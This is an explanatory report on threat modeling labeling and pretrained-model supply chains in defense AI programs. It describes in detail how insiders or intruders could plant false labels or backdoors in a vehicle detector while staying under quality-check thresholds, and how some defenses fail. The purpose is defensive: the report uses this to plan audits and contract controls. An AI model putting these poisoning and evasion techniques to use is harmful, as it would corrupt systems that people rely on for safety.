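# Threat Modeling Data Labeling and Model Supply Chains Across Multiple Contractors in Defense AI Programs

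## The parties, the pipeline and what a threat model does

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. To make a program that finds trucks in satellite photographs, engineers collect photographs in which people have already marked the trucks. The marks are called labels, and the photographs and labels together are the training data. A training procedure then changes the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers agree with the labels. The finished program is called a model.

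The US Department of Defense (DoD, also named the Department of War since September 2025) has a $13.4 billion portfolio for autonomy and AI in fiscal year 2026, according to Lugo and Davis (2026) in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* Several organizations usually share the work on an AI system. A program office, the government team that buys the system and answers for its risk, signs a contract with a prime contractor. The prime contractor trains and integrates the model and hires others for the rest, including a labeling subcontractor. The subcontractor's staff mark the training data by hand or with software, for example by drawing boxes around vehicles. Often a commercial supplier also provides a pretrained model, which it has already trained on its own data. An attacker could enter through any of these organizations, and each sees little of the others'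 work.

A threat model is an organized account of what an adversary could do to a system, at which point, how likely each attack is and how much it would matter. It helps people decide where to spend a limited security budget.

### From imagery to a fielded detector

The work begins with collecting and labeling examples. For instance, a DoD office for commercial technology (DIUx) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency built xView, a public dataset of overhead photographs, with the satellite company DigitalGlobe. The paper *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team picked mines, ports, airfields and other places, cut satellite images of them into one-kilometer squares, and gave the squares to annotators at a single facility. Each annotator took one general category and drew a box around every instance, choosing a narrower class such as "pickup truck" only when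 confident. The finished dataset has about 1 million labeled objects in 60 classes.

The team checked the boxes at three levels. Annotators reviewed one another's work in rotation, and supervisors looked for duplicates, invalid labels and unfinished squares. Experts then labeled six squares from each batch and compared their labels with the annotators'. A batch passed if at least 75% of the annotators' boxes matched an expert's box (precision) and the annotators found at least 95% of the experts' boxes (recall). A batch could therefore pass with a quarter of its boxes wrong. That tolerance is reasonable for honest mistakes in a difficult task, but an attacker who keeps the number of false labels small can stay within it and avoid detection.

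The next step is preprocessing, in which engineers cut large images into pieces that a model can handle. When Lam and colleagues cut the same images at several sizes instead of one, the accuracy of their baseline detector rose from 0.146 to 0.259 on a standard scale from 0 to 1. Whoever controls this step can therefore strongly affect the result without changing any labels. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from Sandia National Laboratories, gives the example of a compromised software library that adds noise to images as it processes them.

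Training a detector from scratch is slow and expensive, so engineers commonly fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on the program's own data. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) used xView in this way. It assessed that a model trained on xView would do very well from high altitude and probably poorly at closer range. A program that flies its cameras lower than a satellite therefore needs its own imagery, which the government often provides as government-furnished data, meaning data it gives a contractor for use under the contract.

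Testing, delivery and updates follow training. Testers run the model on labeled images that were not used to train it. Before delivery, engineers often shrink the model to fit on a small computer, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits. Smith and Ingram count this conversion as a point of attack because researchers have built models in which it brings out hidden behavior that a test of the full-size model would miss. In its guide to managing the cybersecurity risk of AI systems, DoD (2025) notes that the life cycle is not necessarily linear, since new training data, new models or a new technical approach can alter a system in operation.

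The guide also assigns duties by profession. Data scientists acquire and prepare the data, cybersecurity teams protect datasets against unauthorized access and poisoning, and the DoD owners of the project, the data and the system decide who may use them. None of the seven roles it lists covers the person who labels the data. The guide directs DoD organizations to hold their suppliers to the same security standards as themselves, but it leaves each program to work out how to apply those standards to a labeling firm two contracts away.

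### The running example

The program in this example is invented, and all its numbers are illustrative. A program office wants a detector that finds vehicles in overhead imagery. It hires one prime contractor, which hires one labeling subcontractor and licenses one commercial pretrained model. The imagery is government-furnished, and the subcontractor marks 1,000,000 objects in it. That is about the size of xView, but xView's objects are more varied. *cofga* (2021), which introduces another dataset of aerial images, counts only about 280,000 vehicles among them.

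| Stage | Party | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Program office | Overhead imagery from government sources | Government-furnished imagery |
| Labeling | Labeling subcontractor | The imagery, forwarded by the prime contractor, with labeling instructions | 1,000,000 labeled objects |
| Pretraining | Commercial supplier | The supplier's own images and labels | Pretrained model |
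| Fine-tuning | Prime contractor | Pretrained model, imagery, 1,000,000 labeled objects | Vehicle detector |
| Testing | Prime contractor, then program office | Detector, labeled imagery held back from training | Test results and a decision to accept |
| Delivery and updates | Prime contractor | Accepted detector and, later, new imagery from the field | Fielded detector and retrained versions |

### Poisoning, backdoors and the missing line of code

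Poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data or labels to make the trained model misbehave. The attacker may want to make the detector useless, or to make it miss one type of truck while still finding everything else. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalog of attack techniques on AI, classifies adding, removing and changing examples as poisoning, along with altering labels and interfering with data collection.

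A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known case in which a yellow square on a stop sign made a model read it as a speed limit sign, while the model classified clean signs correctly. In the running example, the trigger might be a paint pattern on a vehicle's roof. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning data, and Smith and Ingram cite work in which altering the labels was enough. A dishonest supplier can also build one into a pretrained model before selling it.

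In ordinary software, harmful behavior comes from instructions that a person can read, so a reviewer with the source code may find the offending line and remove it with a patch. In a poisoned model, the training code is correct and the libraries are genuine. The fault came from the training examples, and a reviewer cannot find it by reading the weights because the bad numbers look like all the others. The examples may be long gone by the time anyone looks, and MITRE notes that the behavior can persist after the poisoned data is no longer accessible. To repair the model, engineers would have to retrain it on clean data, which requires knowing which of the 1,000,000 labels to distrust.

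A poisoning attack may not involve a break-in. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien et al., 2019) classifies eleven kinds of deliberate attack by whether the attacker violates access rules. Poisoning is classed as not violating them, because the attacker may be an authorized user who submits bad data through the ordinary channel. In one experiment the paper cites, corrupting 8% of the data used to train a drug-dosing model changed the dose by about 75% for half the patients. The paper also reports that software developers and lawyers who encountered machine learning failures tended to map them onto familiar attacks such as data theft. In a defense program, this mistake can leave poisoning undetected, because access controls and login records are built to catch intruders, and a labeler who draws false boxes is using the account as permitted.

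The contrast is limited because a model is also a file. Some file formats run code when a user opens them, and attackers have used this to spread conventional malware through model-sharing sites. Scanners can look for that code. MITRE catalogs malware inside model files separately from poisoned weights, and a threat model should also separate them, because a clean scan does not rule out poisoned weights.

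Much academic work on attacking AI uses a model's internals to compute inputs that mislead it. Smith and Ingram argue that real attackers who already have access to a network have easier options, such as altering the model or its data directly. If they are right, the handovers between companies deserve more attention than the research literature alone would suggest.

### Drawing the pipeline and marking the handovers

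Threat modeling starts with a drawing of how data moves. For the running example the table above is most of it. The analyst then marks every trust boundary, a point in the pipeline where data or a model passes from one party's control to another's. Even this small program has six:

- imagery from the program office to the prime contractor
- imagery from the prime contractor to the labeling subcontractor
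- labels from the subcontractor back to the prime contractor
- the pretrained model from the commercial supplier to the prime contractor
- the finished detector from the prime contractor to the program office
- new field imagery from the program office to the prime contractor, for retraining

Boundaries matter because they are where checks are possible, and anything left unchecked has to be trusted. *From Models to Services* (2026), which covers models that companies rent out over a network, draws five boundaries between parties that do not trust each other. One separates a model provider from its suppliers of data, saved models and software. The running example has the same boundary behind the commercial supplier, where neither the prime contractor nor the program office is a party to the deal. The paper also observes that the customer hands over data and receives claims about which model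 ran, and that most research does not examine this exchange because it assumes the provider can be trusted.

### Listing what could go wrong

At each boundary, the analyst lists what an adversary could do. A checklist helps because people otherwise tend to list the attacks they have read about recently. STRIDE, Microsoft's long-established checklist, stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Smith and Ingram point to a 2022 adaptation of it for machine learning.

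The STRIDE categories can be applied to the labels a subcontractor returns. Someone could log in as a labeler (spoofing) or change the bounding boxes on their way to the prime contractor (tampering). If the software doesn't record who drew each box, a labeler could deny having drawn a false one (repudiation). Someone could copy the imagery (information disclosure) or lock the labeling platform the week before a deadline (denial of service). A labeler's account could also give access to the prime contractor's training servers (elevation of privilege). Only some of these threats are specific to machine learning, and the more familiar ones are often easier to carry out.

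ATLAS supplies the AI-specific part of the list. MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, modeled it on ATT&CK, its older catalog of conventional cyberattacks. MITRE says ATLAS draws on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, which attack systems to test them. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims, such as getting in or staying in, and lists techniques for achieving them. Each technique is rated Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, a maturity scale that runs roughly from research results to use by real adversaries. DoD relies heavily on ATLAS in its own guide, which matches threats to the phases of a system's life.

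For a program with several contractors, the central entry is AI Supply Chain Compromise, which MITRE divides into hardware, software, data, models, container registries (stores of packaged software) and tools for AI agents. The data entry covers labeling explicitly, noting that private datasets often require outside labeling services and that an attacker can poison a dataset by modifying the labels they produce. MITRE rates this entry Realized, but the rating is not conclusive for the running example. The entry also covers public datasets and files containing ordinary malware, and an incident involving either could account for the rating. Poisoned model weights have the middle rating, Demonstrated, and hardware tampering has the lowest. Realized means that somebody has carried out the attack, and none of the ratings tell a program office how often attacks occur.

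A second list, from allied governments, is organized by component. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025, 2026) published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025, then revised and expanded it in March 2026 with seven partner agencies, including the US National Security Agency. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists six components that a supplier may have to find or manage: data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Its intended readers range from organizations that develop AI in-house to those that outsource everything and provide only the training data. The program office in the running example is close to the latter.

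In the example, the imagery and the 1,000,000 labeled objects are data, the pretrained model and the finished detector are models, and the prime contractor's training libraries are software. The supplier of the pretrained model also has data, models and software on its side of the boundary. Infrastructure means the servers and networks on which the prime contractor trains, and hardware includes the specialized processors in them. The table of stages follows only the data, so an analyst who works from the table alone would miss the infrastructure and hardware.

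Third-party services are the component most likely to change the drawing. They include rented storage and computing and, in the example, perhaps the labeling software. If the subcontractor rents that software from another company, the pipeline gains a fifth party that the program office may never have heard of. For this reason, NCSC-NZ tells organizations to identify subcontractors as well as direct suppliers, and warns that working with third parties can blur responsibilities and leave gaps.

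NCSC-NZ also describes the limits of two checks. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, confirms that the file is the one the source published, but it cannot reveal tampering that took place before publication. Performance tests that compare a model's results with reference data are invalid if someone has poisoned the reference data too. In the running example, the program office keeps back labeled imagery for its acceptance test. If the subcontractor that labels the training data also labels this imagery, one dishonest team could corrupt both the training data and the test.

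The guidance cites joint reporting that adversaries are already poisoning training data, and 2025 research that found several victims, but it names no incident and gives no figure for how often any of this happens.

### Ranking and deciding

Every boundary will produce more threats than a program can afford to address, so the analyst ranks them by likelihood and consequence. Likelihood is the chance that something happens in a stated period, such as a year or the length of the contract. Consequence is the harm if it does. For a pipeline it helps to keep two likelihoods apart. The stage likelihood is the estimated chance that one stage, say labeling, suffers a compromise in the period. The program likelihood is the estimated chance that at least one stage does. The simplest way to rank is to multiply:

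risk = likelihood × consequence

A risk score that multiplies likelihood by impact is only as good as those two estimates, and it can hide important differences. Late labels are fairly likely and would delay the work by some weeks. Labels that teach the detector to overlook one type of vehicle are much less likely but could get people killed. The two risks might have similar scores, but few program offices would treat them alike. Many security teams therefore use grades instead of numbers. For machine learning, Microsoft used what Siva Kumar and colleagues call a bug bar, which lists AI weaknesses beside ordinary software ones and rates each as critical, important and so on. Teams can agree on grades more quickly, but grades can't be added up across companies, which is a problem when each party estimates the risk at its own stage.

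In the last step, the program office decides how to handle each threat near the top of the list. It can reduce the threat, make a contractor responsible for handling it, accept it, or drop the part of the design that creates it. In the running example, it might pay a second firm to relabel a random sample of the 1,000,000 objects. It could also demand provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and who changed it, or an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the datasets, models and software in the system. NCSC-NZ recommends the bill of materials. The program office puts whatever it cannot fix on a tracked list of open weaknesses for the official who decides whether the system may run.

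It is unclear how much help program offices get with such choices. Lugo and Davis followed a hypothetical AI program and a conventional software program through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, DoD's main route for buying software, and checked whether written policy gave usable direction at each decision. It did for general cybersecurity, but direction on governing training data and tracing a model's origins was weak or absent, and supplementary documents filled only part of the gap. Because the study examined only documents, it cannot show what experienced program offices do in practice. It suggests, however, that an office that wants labeling records from a subcontractor will have to think of the requirement itself and write it into the contract before work begins.

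The exercise starts again whenever the pipeline changes, for example with a new version of the pretrained model, a different labeling firm or retraining on field imagery. The drawing may look the same, but the model, company or data at one of its handovers is different, so the old estimate of likelihood there may no longer hold.

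## Labeling by subcontractors

Suppose, for illustration, that the labeling subcontractor in the running example has 100 labelers who each mark 10,000 of the 1,000,000 objects, and that an honest labeler gets 2% of objects wrong. Even with no adversary, the dataset then contains about 20,000 errors. Suppose also that an adversary wants the detector to report one type of military truck as a bus, and so tries to get 500 of these trucks labeled "bus" in the data. How hard this is depends on the steps between a raw image and a finished label, because different people can change the label at each step.

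### From the labeling guide to the finished label

A labeling guide defines each class and tells labelers what to do with awkward cases, such as a truck half hidden by trees. The prime contractor usually writes it and revises it as questions come in. An adversary would gain more from a hostile edit to the guide than from a dishonest labeler. If a new rule told labelers to mark any long vehicle with a canvas roof as a bus, honest labelers would produce false labels and agree on them. The subcontractor's quality checks would show nothing wrong, since they measure whether labels follow the guide. Someone at the program office who knows vehicles would have to read the guide to catch the edit. A signed record of changes would then show who added the rule. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued with American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, recommends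 that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision.

The labeling platform, the software in which labelers draw their boxes, then divides the images into tasks and assigns them. If labelers can pick their own tasks, one dishonest labeler can look for the right trucks and falsify 500 labels alone. Random assignment makes this much harder. A labeler who marks 1% of the objects will see about 1% of the trucks, so 500 false labels from one person would require about 50,000 such trucks in the imagery. Someone using a stolen password faces the same limit on each account, but the false labels appear under the name of a labeler the firm trusts. The firm can look for evidence of the theft in the login records, such as a new location or odd hours, and in sudden changes in the labeler's speed or accuracy.

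To save time, a subcontractor may have a model draw provisional boxes on the images for labelers to correct. A flawed model repeats the same mistake across the images, and tired or careless labelers will accept many of its incorrect boxes, so the mistake can appear in the work of dozens of people. Asking several people to label the same image helps less than usual, because they all start from the same suggestion. The subcontractor can expose the problem by giving labelers some images without the provisional boxes and comparing the results.

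In repeat labeling, several people mark the same image without seeing one another's work, and the firm computes an agreement score. The simplest score is the share of objects on which two labelers chose the same class, which makes careless workers look good when one class dominates. If 95% of the vehicles are cars, a worker who clicks "car" every time agrees with a careful colleague on 95% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

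kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For this worker both agreements are 95%, so kappa is zero.

Repeat labeling also forces a dishonest labeler to find accomplices. Suppose the platform gives each truck to three of the 100 labelers at random, and the majority decides. If 20 labelers are colluding, 15,200 of the 161,700 possible trios contain exactly two of them and 1,140 contain three, so they win the vote on about 10% of the trucks. On another 39%, one colluding labeler votes "bus" against two honest labelers, and anyone who sorts the disagreements by class will notice a problem with trucks and buses. With only five colluding labelers, they win the vote on 0.6% of the trucks. However, the program pays for three labels instead of one.

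Test questions are objects whose correct labels the firm already knows, mixed in with the ordinary work. If 200 of a labeler's 10,000 objects are test questions, an honest labeler gets about four wrong. Someone who clicks at random to get paid will get far more wrong, so test questions are good at catching this kind of fraud. They are poor at catching a saboteur who mislabels only the trucks, because that person fails a question only if it shows one of those trucks. A saboteur could also change the answer key. If the key lists the truck as a "bus", honest labelers fail the test and their supervisor tells them to use the wrong label. The prime contractor should therefore write some of the questions itself and keep the answers.

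When labelers disagree, a senior labeler usually decides the label, a step called adjudication that gives a few people a lot of power. With three labels per object and a 2% error rate, at least one labeler is wrong on about 6% of objects (1 − 0.98³), which sends about 59,000 of every million objects to adjudication. An adjudicator under pressure, from debt or from a foreign intelligence service, could decide every disputed truck in the adversary's favor. Even 500 such decisions would be less than 1% of the caseload, and each would be easy to excuse because the case was hard. The firm could catch the insider by comparing how often each adjudicator overrules a majority, or by having a second adjudicator decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the first decisions.

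Finally, the prime contractor checks a sample of the delivery and accepts or rejects it. The labels are now rows in a file, and anyone with write access, labeler or not, can change 500 of them in a minute. A checksum reveals changes made in transit. For earlier changes, NSA recommends an append-only log, so that nobody can alter the data without leaving a trace. Neither control detects a false label that a labeler entered and signed, so someone still has to review the labels.

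### Who labels for DoD

Early in Project Maven, DoD's program for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery, some of the labeling was crowdsourced. Emails obtained by The Intercept (2019) show that Google, then a Maven contractor, sent raw images and labeling instructions in October 2017 to CrowdFlower (later renamed Figure Eight), a platform that gives small online tasks to people around the world. A Figure Eight account executive confirmed the company's role and said that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. The platform had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia as well as the United States. The Intercept reported no sabotage, but nothing in its account suggests that a foreign agent would have had trouble signing up, although the client's anonymity would have made it hard for the agent to recognize which tasks mattered.

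DoD has bought language data in a similar way. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), found $17 million in military contracts for such data held by the Australian company Appen between 2005 and 2020. Appen's workers included Somali speakers in Kenya, one of them in a refugee camp, who transcribed recordings without knowing for whom. Nine former managers said the company closely guarded the details of its military projects, and the reporters could not establish whether particular transcription jobs were for DoD. A program office might have the same trouble finding out years later who had labeled its data.

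Maven's imagery labeling has since moved to firms that work directly for the government. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven in 2022. In July 2024 it gave Scale AI, a large commercial labeling company, a one-year, $24 million bridge contract for Maven labels, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*. Two months later NGA (2024) asked for bids on a successor called Sequoia, a single-award contract that it described as its largest data labeling effort to date. On September 25, 2025, NGA awarded Sequoia to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company founded in 2020. The government can spend up to $708.3 million under the contract, but actual orders may be much smaller. The contract runs for three years with an option for four more, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*.

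In Sequoia, unlike in the running example, the government hires the labeling firm itself. The government would then presumably give the labels to a model developer as government-furnished data, and the developer would have no contract with the labelers.

Enabled Intelligence does all its labeling in-house instead of sending it abroad. In Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI*, its chief executive, Peter Kant, put the staff at more than 130, about 60% of them neurodivergent. The company doubled its workforce in the last week of October 2025 and doubled it again by early November. If those figures are exact, three out of four employees were new within about two weeks, and new labelers have no record of past accuracy to compare their work against. Many had some preparation. Melwood (2025), a nonprofit that trains people with disabilities, says that more than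 130 people have graduated from the boot camps it runs with the company, where they practiced marking vehicles, aircraft and train tracks on satellite images. Melwood also puts the company's accuracy above 95%, but it is a partner and doesn't say how accuracy was measured. If the figure is right, a dataset of 1,000,000 objects could still contain up to 50,000 errors, 100 times the adversary's 500.

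In Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*, Enabled Intelligence names its partners as BAE Systems, Vantor (formerly Maxar Intelligence), Whiteboard Federal "and others". It later added Seekr, whose software runs AI agents, to its work on national security programs, including some with NGA, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Partner to Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*. None of these accounts specifies which partner, if any, draws boxes, supplies the pre-labeling model or runs the platform. NGA posted the full request for proposals on a classified site, so outsiders cannot check what the contract requires of the partners. Other terms that NGA (2025) drafted for contractors give some idea of its usual standard. They require a current Top Secret clearance for all contractor personnel and enroll them in continuous vetting.

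### One cleared firm or a dispersed crowd

A cleared firm knows its workers' names, can watch them work and can report them to the police. It can also handle classified imagery, which a program cannot lawfully send to anonymous crowd workers. Many defense programs therefore have to use a cleared firm, regardless of how the risks compare.

Each crowd worker handles very little of the data, but this protects the labels less than it seems to. If 10,000 people each marked 100 objects in the running example, a ring with 20% of the accounts would need 2,000 of them, compared with 20 people at the cleared firm. However, recruiting 20 cleared employees is slow and dangerous, and any one of them might report the approach, while one person with some software might open hundreds of accounts on a platform that does not verify identities. Low pay also gives honest crowd workers a reason to rush, and their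 errors help hide the adversary's.

Crowd workers may live in forty countries, but they all log in to one company's platform, and an intruder with administrator access there could change any label. Figure Eight was as much a single point of failure for Maven's early labels as Enabled Intelligence may be for later ones. With Sequoia, however, an adversary knows exactly which firm holds the contract, because both NGA and the company announced it. The contract also serves many programs, so an intruder at the firm could damage several detectors.

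For a program like the running example, the cleared firm seems the better choice. Its main weakness is that the same managers may run the platform, choose the adjudicators, write the test questions and report the accuracy. A program office can correct this cheaply by giving at least one of those jobs to someone else.

### Break-ins and junk work at commercial labeling firms

Mercor, a commercial labeling firm, recruits experts to produce training data for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the firm had confirmed a security breach. The incident began when a hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code harvested passwords and other credentials, and developers removed it within hours. Mercor described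 itself as one of thousands of companies affected.

The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages. Nolan could not establish how the gang got the data, and treated reports that customers' datasets were exposed as unconfirmed. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating and that a class action lawsuit covered more than 40,000 people.

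None of these reports mentions altered labels, so the Mercor breach is evidence about theft, not poisoning. But stolen credentials may allow an intruder to write as well as read, and a firm that doesn't know how the intruder got in will struggle to prove that its labels are unchanged unless it keeps the kind of log that NSA recommends. Theft alone could also harm a defense program, because an adversary would learn from a stolen labeling guide which vehicles the detector looks for and which cases its makers find difficult.

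Internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.* and summarized by the news site Futurism describe a Scale AI program that helped to train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors who were supposed to be experts flooded the program with gibberish, false information and chatbot-generated text, and in many cases Scale paid them anyway. Scale counts four years of work on Maven, which probably overlapped with this period, but nothing in the account connects these contributors to Maven or to any imagery. The case does show that a large, well-funded firm can pay for bad work over many months. These contributors made little effort to hide what they were doing, so a careful saboteur would probably have been at least as likely to get bad work accepted in that program.

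Scale continued to do business with the government after the episode. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports that DoD raised an agreement with the company from $100 million to $500 million in May 2026. However, that agreement covers sifting data and supporting decisions, and the report does not mention labeling.

### How many false labels an attack needs

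The running example assumes 500 false labels. Experiments give some idea of whether this is realistic, although most use small photographs rather than overhead imagery.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied FLIP, an attack in which the adversary changes only the labels, not the images. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny training pictures in ten classes such as truck, deer, dog and cat. With 1,500 labels changed, or 3%, the trained model put 99.7% of the pictures that carried the trigger into the adversary's class. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 92.6% to 89.5%. With a different trigger, a small patch in the corner, the attack succeeded on 32.4% of pictures in their test, although FLIP's inventors had reported 99.9%.

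This adversary is stronger than a typical labeler because deciding which labels to change requires all the training images and the computing power to train models on them. A labeler who sees a random 1% of the images has neither, though an intruder with access to the platform's storage might.

Dey and Islam then tried to find the false labels without trusted data. One check compares a picture's label with the labels of the pictures most similar to it. When they measured similarity with a model trained on the poisoned labels, the check was nearly useless. In an attack that relabeled dogs as cats, it rated a false label as more suspicious than a true one 54.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they used DINOv2, a public image model that was not trained on those labels, the figure was 96.7%. Because a model that has learned from false labels is bad at detecting them, the prime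 contractor should not screen a delivery with the detector it has just trained on that delivery.

The defenses differed in how well they worked and how much data they deleted. On the attack that turned trucks into deer, the defense that the FLIP paper recommends cut the attack's success to about 1%. It deleted 20% of every class to do so, although false labels made up only 3% of the data. A method that compares each picture with the average of its class did better on both accuracy and safety while deleting 6%. On three pairs of more similar classes, such as dogs and cats or cars and trucks, about a quarter of the attack survived this method. A truck and a bus seen from above are more like those pairs than like a truck and a deer. The method that did best against a fixed attack was also the first that an attacker who knew about it could evade.

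Dey and Islam recommend judging a defense by the safety of the retrained model rather than by how many false labels it finds, because defenses that found more false labels did not always produce safer models. This is sound advice for researchers, but a program office would find it hard to follow. Dey and Islam could measure the attack's success because they knew the trigger, but a program office would not know it and could measure only accuracy on ordinary images, which barely changes.

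Object detectors may be harder to poison than image classifiers. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organization TNO report one of the few tests on military vehicles. They put visible patches into some of the images in a small dataset of military and civilian vehicles and changed the annotations to match. The attack could work, but only after they had poisoned a substantial part of the data, and they doubt that it is practical. The existing patch-detection methods they tried did poorly. Their own method, which trains a network to compress and rebuild pieces of images and flags those it rebuilds badly, did better. They say that evaluating the risk properly will take larger and more representative military datasets. The attack would also be hard for a labeling subcontractor to carry out if the prime contractor trained on its own copies of the images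 and took back only the labels.

Liezenga and colleagues add that a detector that fails completely on one class will stand out in testing if someone other than the dishonest labelers labeled the test images, so an adversary has reason to prefer subtler changes. *ShrinkBox* (2025), a study of driver-assistance systems, argues that missing boxes, misplaced boxes and wrong classes are easy to spot on inspection, and tests an attack that only shrinks some boxes. The attack succeeded 96.4% of the time with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, and it made the system's distance estimates more than three times worse on the poisoned images. Shrunken boxes could also pass an acceptance check. Under a common rule, two boxes match if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover together. A box that lies inside the true one, with each side a quarter shorter, still covers 56% of it (0.75²)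 and counts as correct.

The experiments suggest that 500 false labels in 1,000,000 is a generous assumption about the adversary's skill. That is 0.05% of the data, while the FLIP experiment used 3%, which would be 30,000 labels here. Dey and Islam tested only one dataset size, so their results cannot show whether an attack needs a fixed share of the labels or a fixed number. If it needs a fixed share, an ordinary audit has a good chance of exposing it, because 30,000 extra errors would raise the error rate from 2% to about 5%. The 500-label case is the one to plan for because it is much harder to detect.

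### What an auditor would find

An auditor checks a sample of labels against the images. Suppose the auditor picks 1,000 of the 1,000,000 labels at random. Each has a 0.05% chance of being one of the adversary's, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1,000 ≈ 39%

Even if the sample includes a malicious label, the auditor is unlikely to recognize it. The sample also contains about 20 honest errors, a number that varies by four or five between samples by chance, so one malicious label among 21 wrong ones looks like an ordinary mistake. To have a 95% chance of including at least one malicious label, the auditor would need to sample about 6,000 labels, which would also contain about 120 honest errors.

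An auditor is much more likely to detect the attack by sampling within the affected label. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 objects labeled "bus" are the adversary's trucks. A sample of 100 bus labels should turn up about 10 trucks and the usual two honest errors. Honest labelers with a 2% error rate would make 10 or more errors in 100 labels less than once in 10,000 audits.

| Labels the auditor samples | Sample size | Expected malicious labels | Expected honest errors | Chance of at least one malicious label |
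|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 1,000 | 0.5 | 20 | 39% |
| Whole dataset | 6,000 | 3 | 120 | 95% |
| The class with the false labels | 100 | 10 | 2 | Over 99.9% |
| The 10,000 labels of one person who made all 500 false ones | 100 | 5 | 2 | 99% |

The auditor does not know which class to check, but can check all of them. If the detector had 20 classes, checking 100 labels from each would take 2,000 checks, twice as many as the first audit, and would be far more likely to expose the attack. Checking 100 labels from each of the 100 labelers would take 10,000 checks and would help only if the culprit worked alone.

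The FLIP attack would have been vulnerable to such a check, even though the automated defenses struggled with it. In the attack on trucks, 1,209 of the 1,500 false labels were "deer", about a fifth of all the pictures with that label. A person who looked at 100 pictures labeled "deer" would have found about 20 that showed something else. The adversary could avoid this by spreading the false labels over more classes, and Dey and Islam point out that nothing in the attack guarantees the concentration. Spreading them might weaken the attack, but their experiments do not show by how much.

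An audit that samples only labels will miss objects that were never labeled. If dishonest labelers left the 500 trucks unmarked instead of calling them buses, an auditor could check every label in the dataset without discovering this. The auditor also has to sample squares of imagery and search them for unmarked vehicles, as the experts who checked xView did when they measured recall. To detect shrunken boxes, the auditor can compare the average box size for each type of vehicle with the vehicle's real dimensions. This is easier in overhead imagery than in street photographs because the scale of overhead imagery is usually known.

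Every audit also needs a reviewer whose answers are better than the labelers'. If the subcontractor audits itself, a dishonest manager can choose the sample. The program office can instead pay a second firm to relabel a sample without seeing the first firm's labels. Two honest firms with error rates of 2% would disagree on about 4% of objects, so 100 bus labels would produce about four disagreements in a clean dataset and about 14 in the poisoned one. The difference is detectable even though the second firm also makes mistakes.

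Relabeling all 1,000,000 objects would cost as much as the original work and produce around 40,000 honest disagreements. It would be useful mainly if someone sorted the disagreements by which class replaced which, so that 500 trucks labeled as buses stood out from thousands of scattered mistakes. Most programs would spend the money better by relabeling a few thousand objects spread across every class.

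The two firms also have to be independent in practice. If both use the same pre-labeling model and it labels the truck a bus, their labelers may both leave the error in place, and the program office will take their agreement as confirmation.

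## Commercial pretrained models

Suppliers usually finish a pretrained model before the program begins, and they sell the same model to many customers. An audit of the program's own labels will not reveal whether somebody tampered with the model during its development.

### What arrives and what stays behind

A pretrained model usually arrives as a folder of files. The largest holds the weights, and a configuration file lists settings such as the expected image size and class names. Loading code rebuilds the model from these files. A wrapper, which is code around the model, prepares each input and turns the raw output into what the user sees. For a vehicle detector, the wrapper might cut a large image into pieces and discard boxes with low confidence scores. Some suppliers deliver no files and host the model on their own servers. The customer sends an image over a network and receives the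 boxes.

| Part | If the supplier delivers the files | If the supplier hosts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The prime contractor can scan, test and store them | The supplier keeps them |
| Configuration and wrapper | The prime contractor can read them | The supplier can change them without notice |
| Training data and names of labelers | The supplier normally keeps them | The supplier normally keeps them |
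| Earlier models it came from | The supplier may or may not name them | The supplier may or may not name them |
| Version in use | The copy on the prime contractor's disk | Whatever the supplier is running that day |

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 12 people who use models from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, and an analysis of 63,182 models there. It identifies three problems: missing information about how a model was made, gaps between claimed and actual performance, and security risks. The interviewees commonly chose models from large companies such as Google and Meta, partly because they believed that those companies clean their datasets carefully. They were relying on reputation, since customers normally cannot inspect the data. The interview sample is small, but a defense contractor choosing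 a model has much the same information as the interviewees had.

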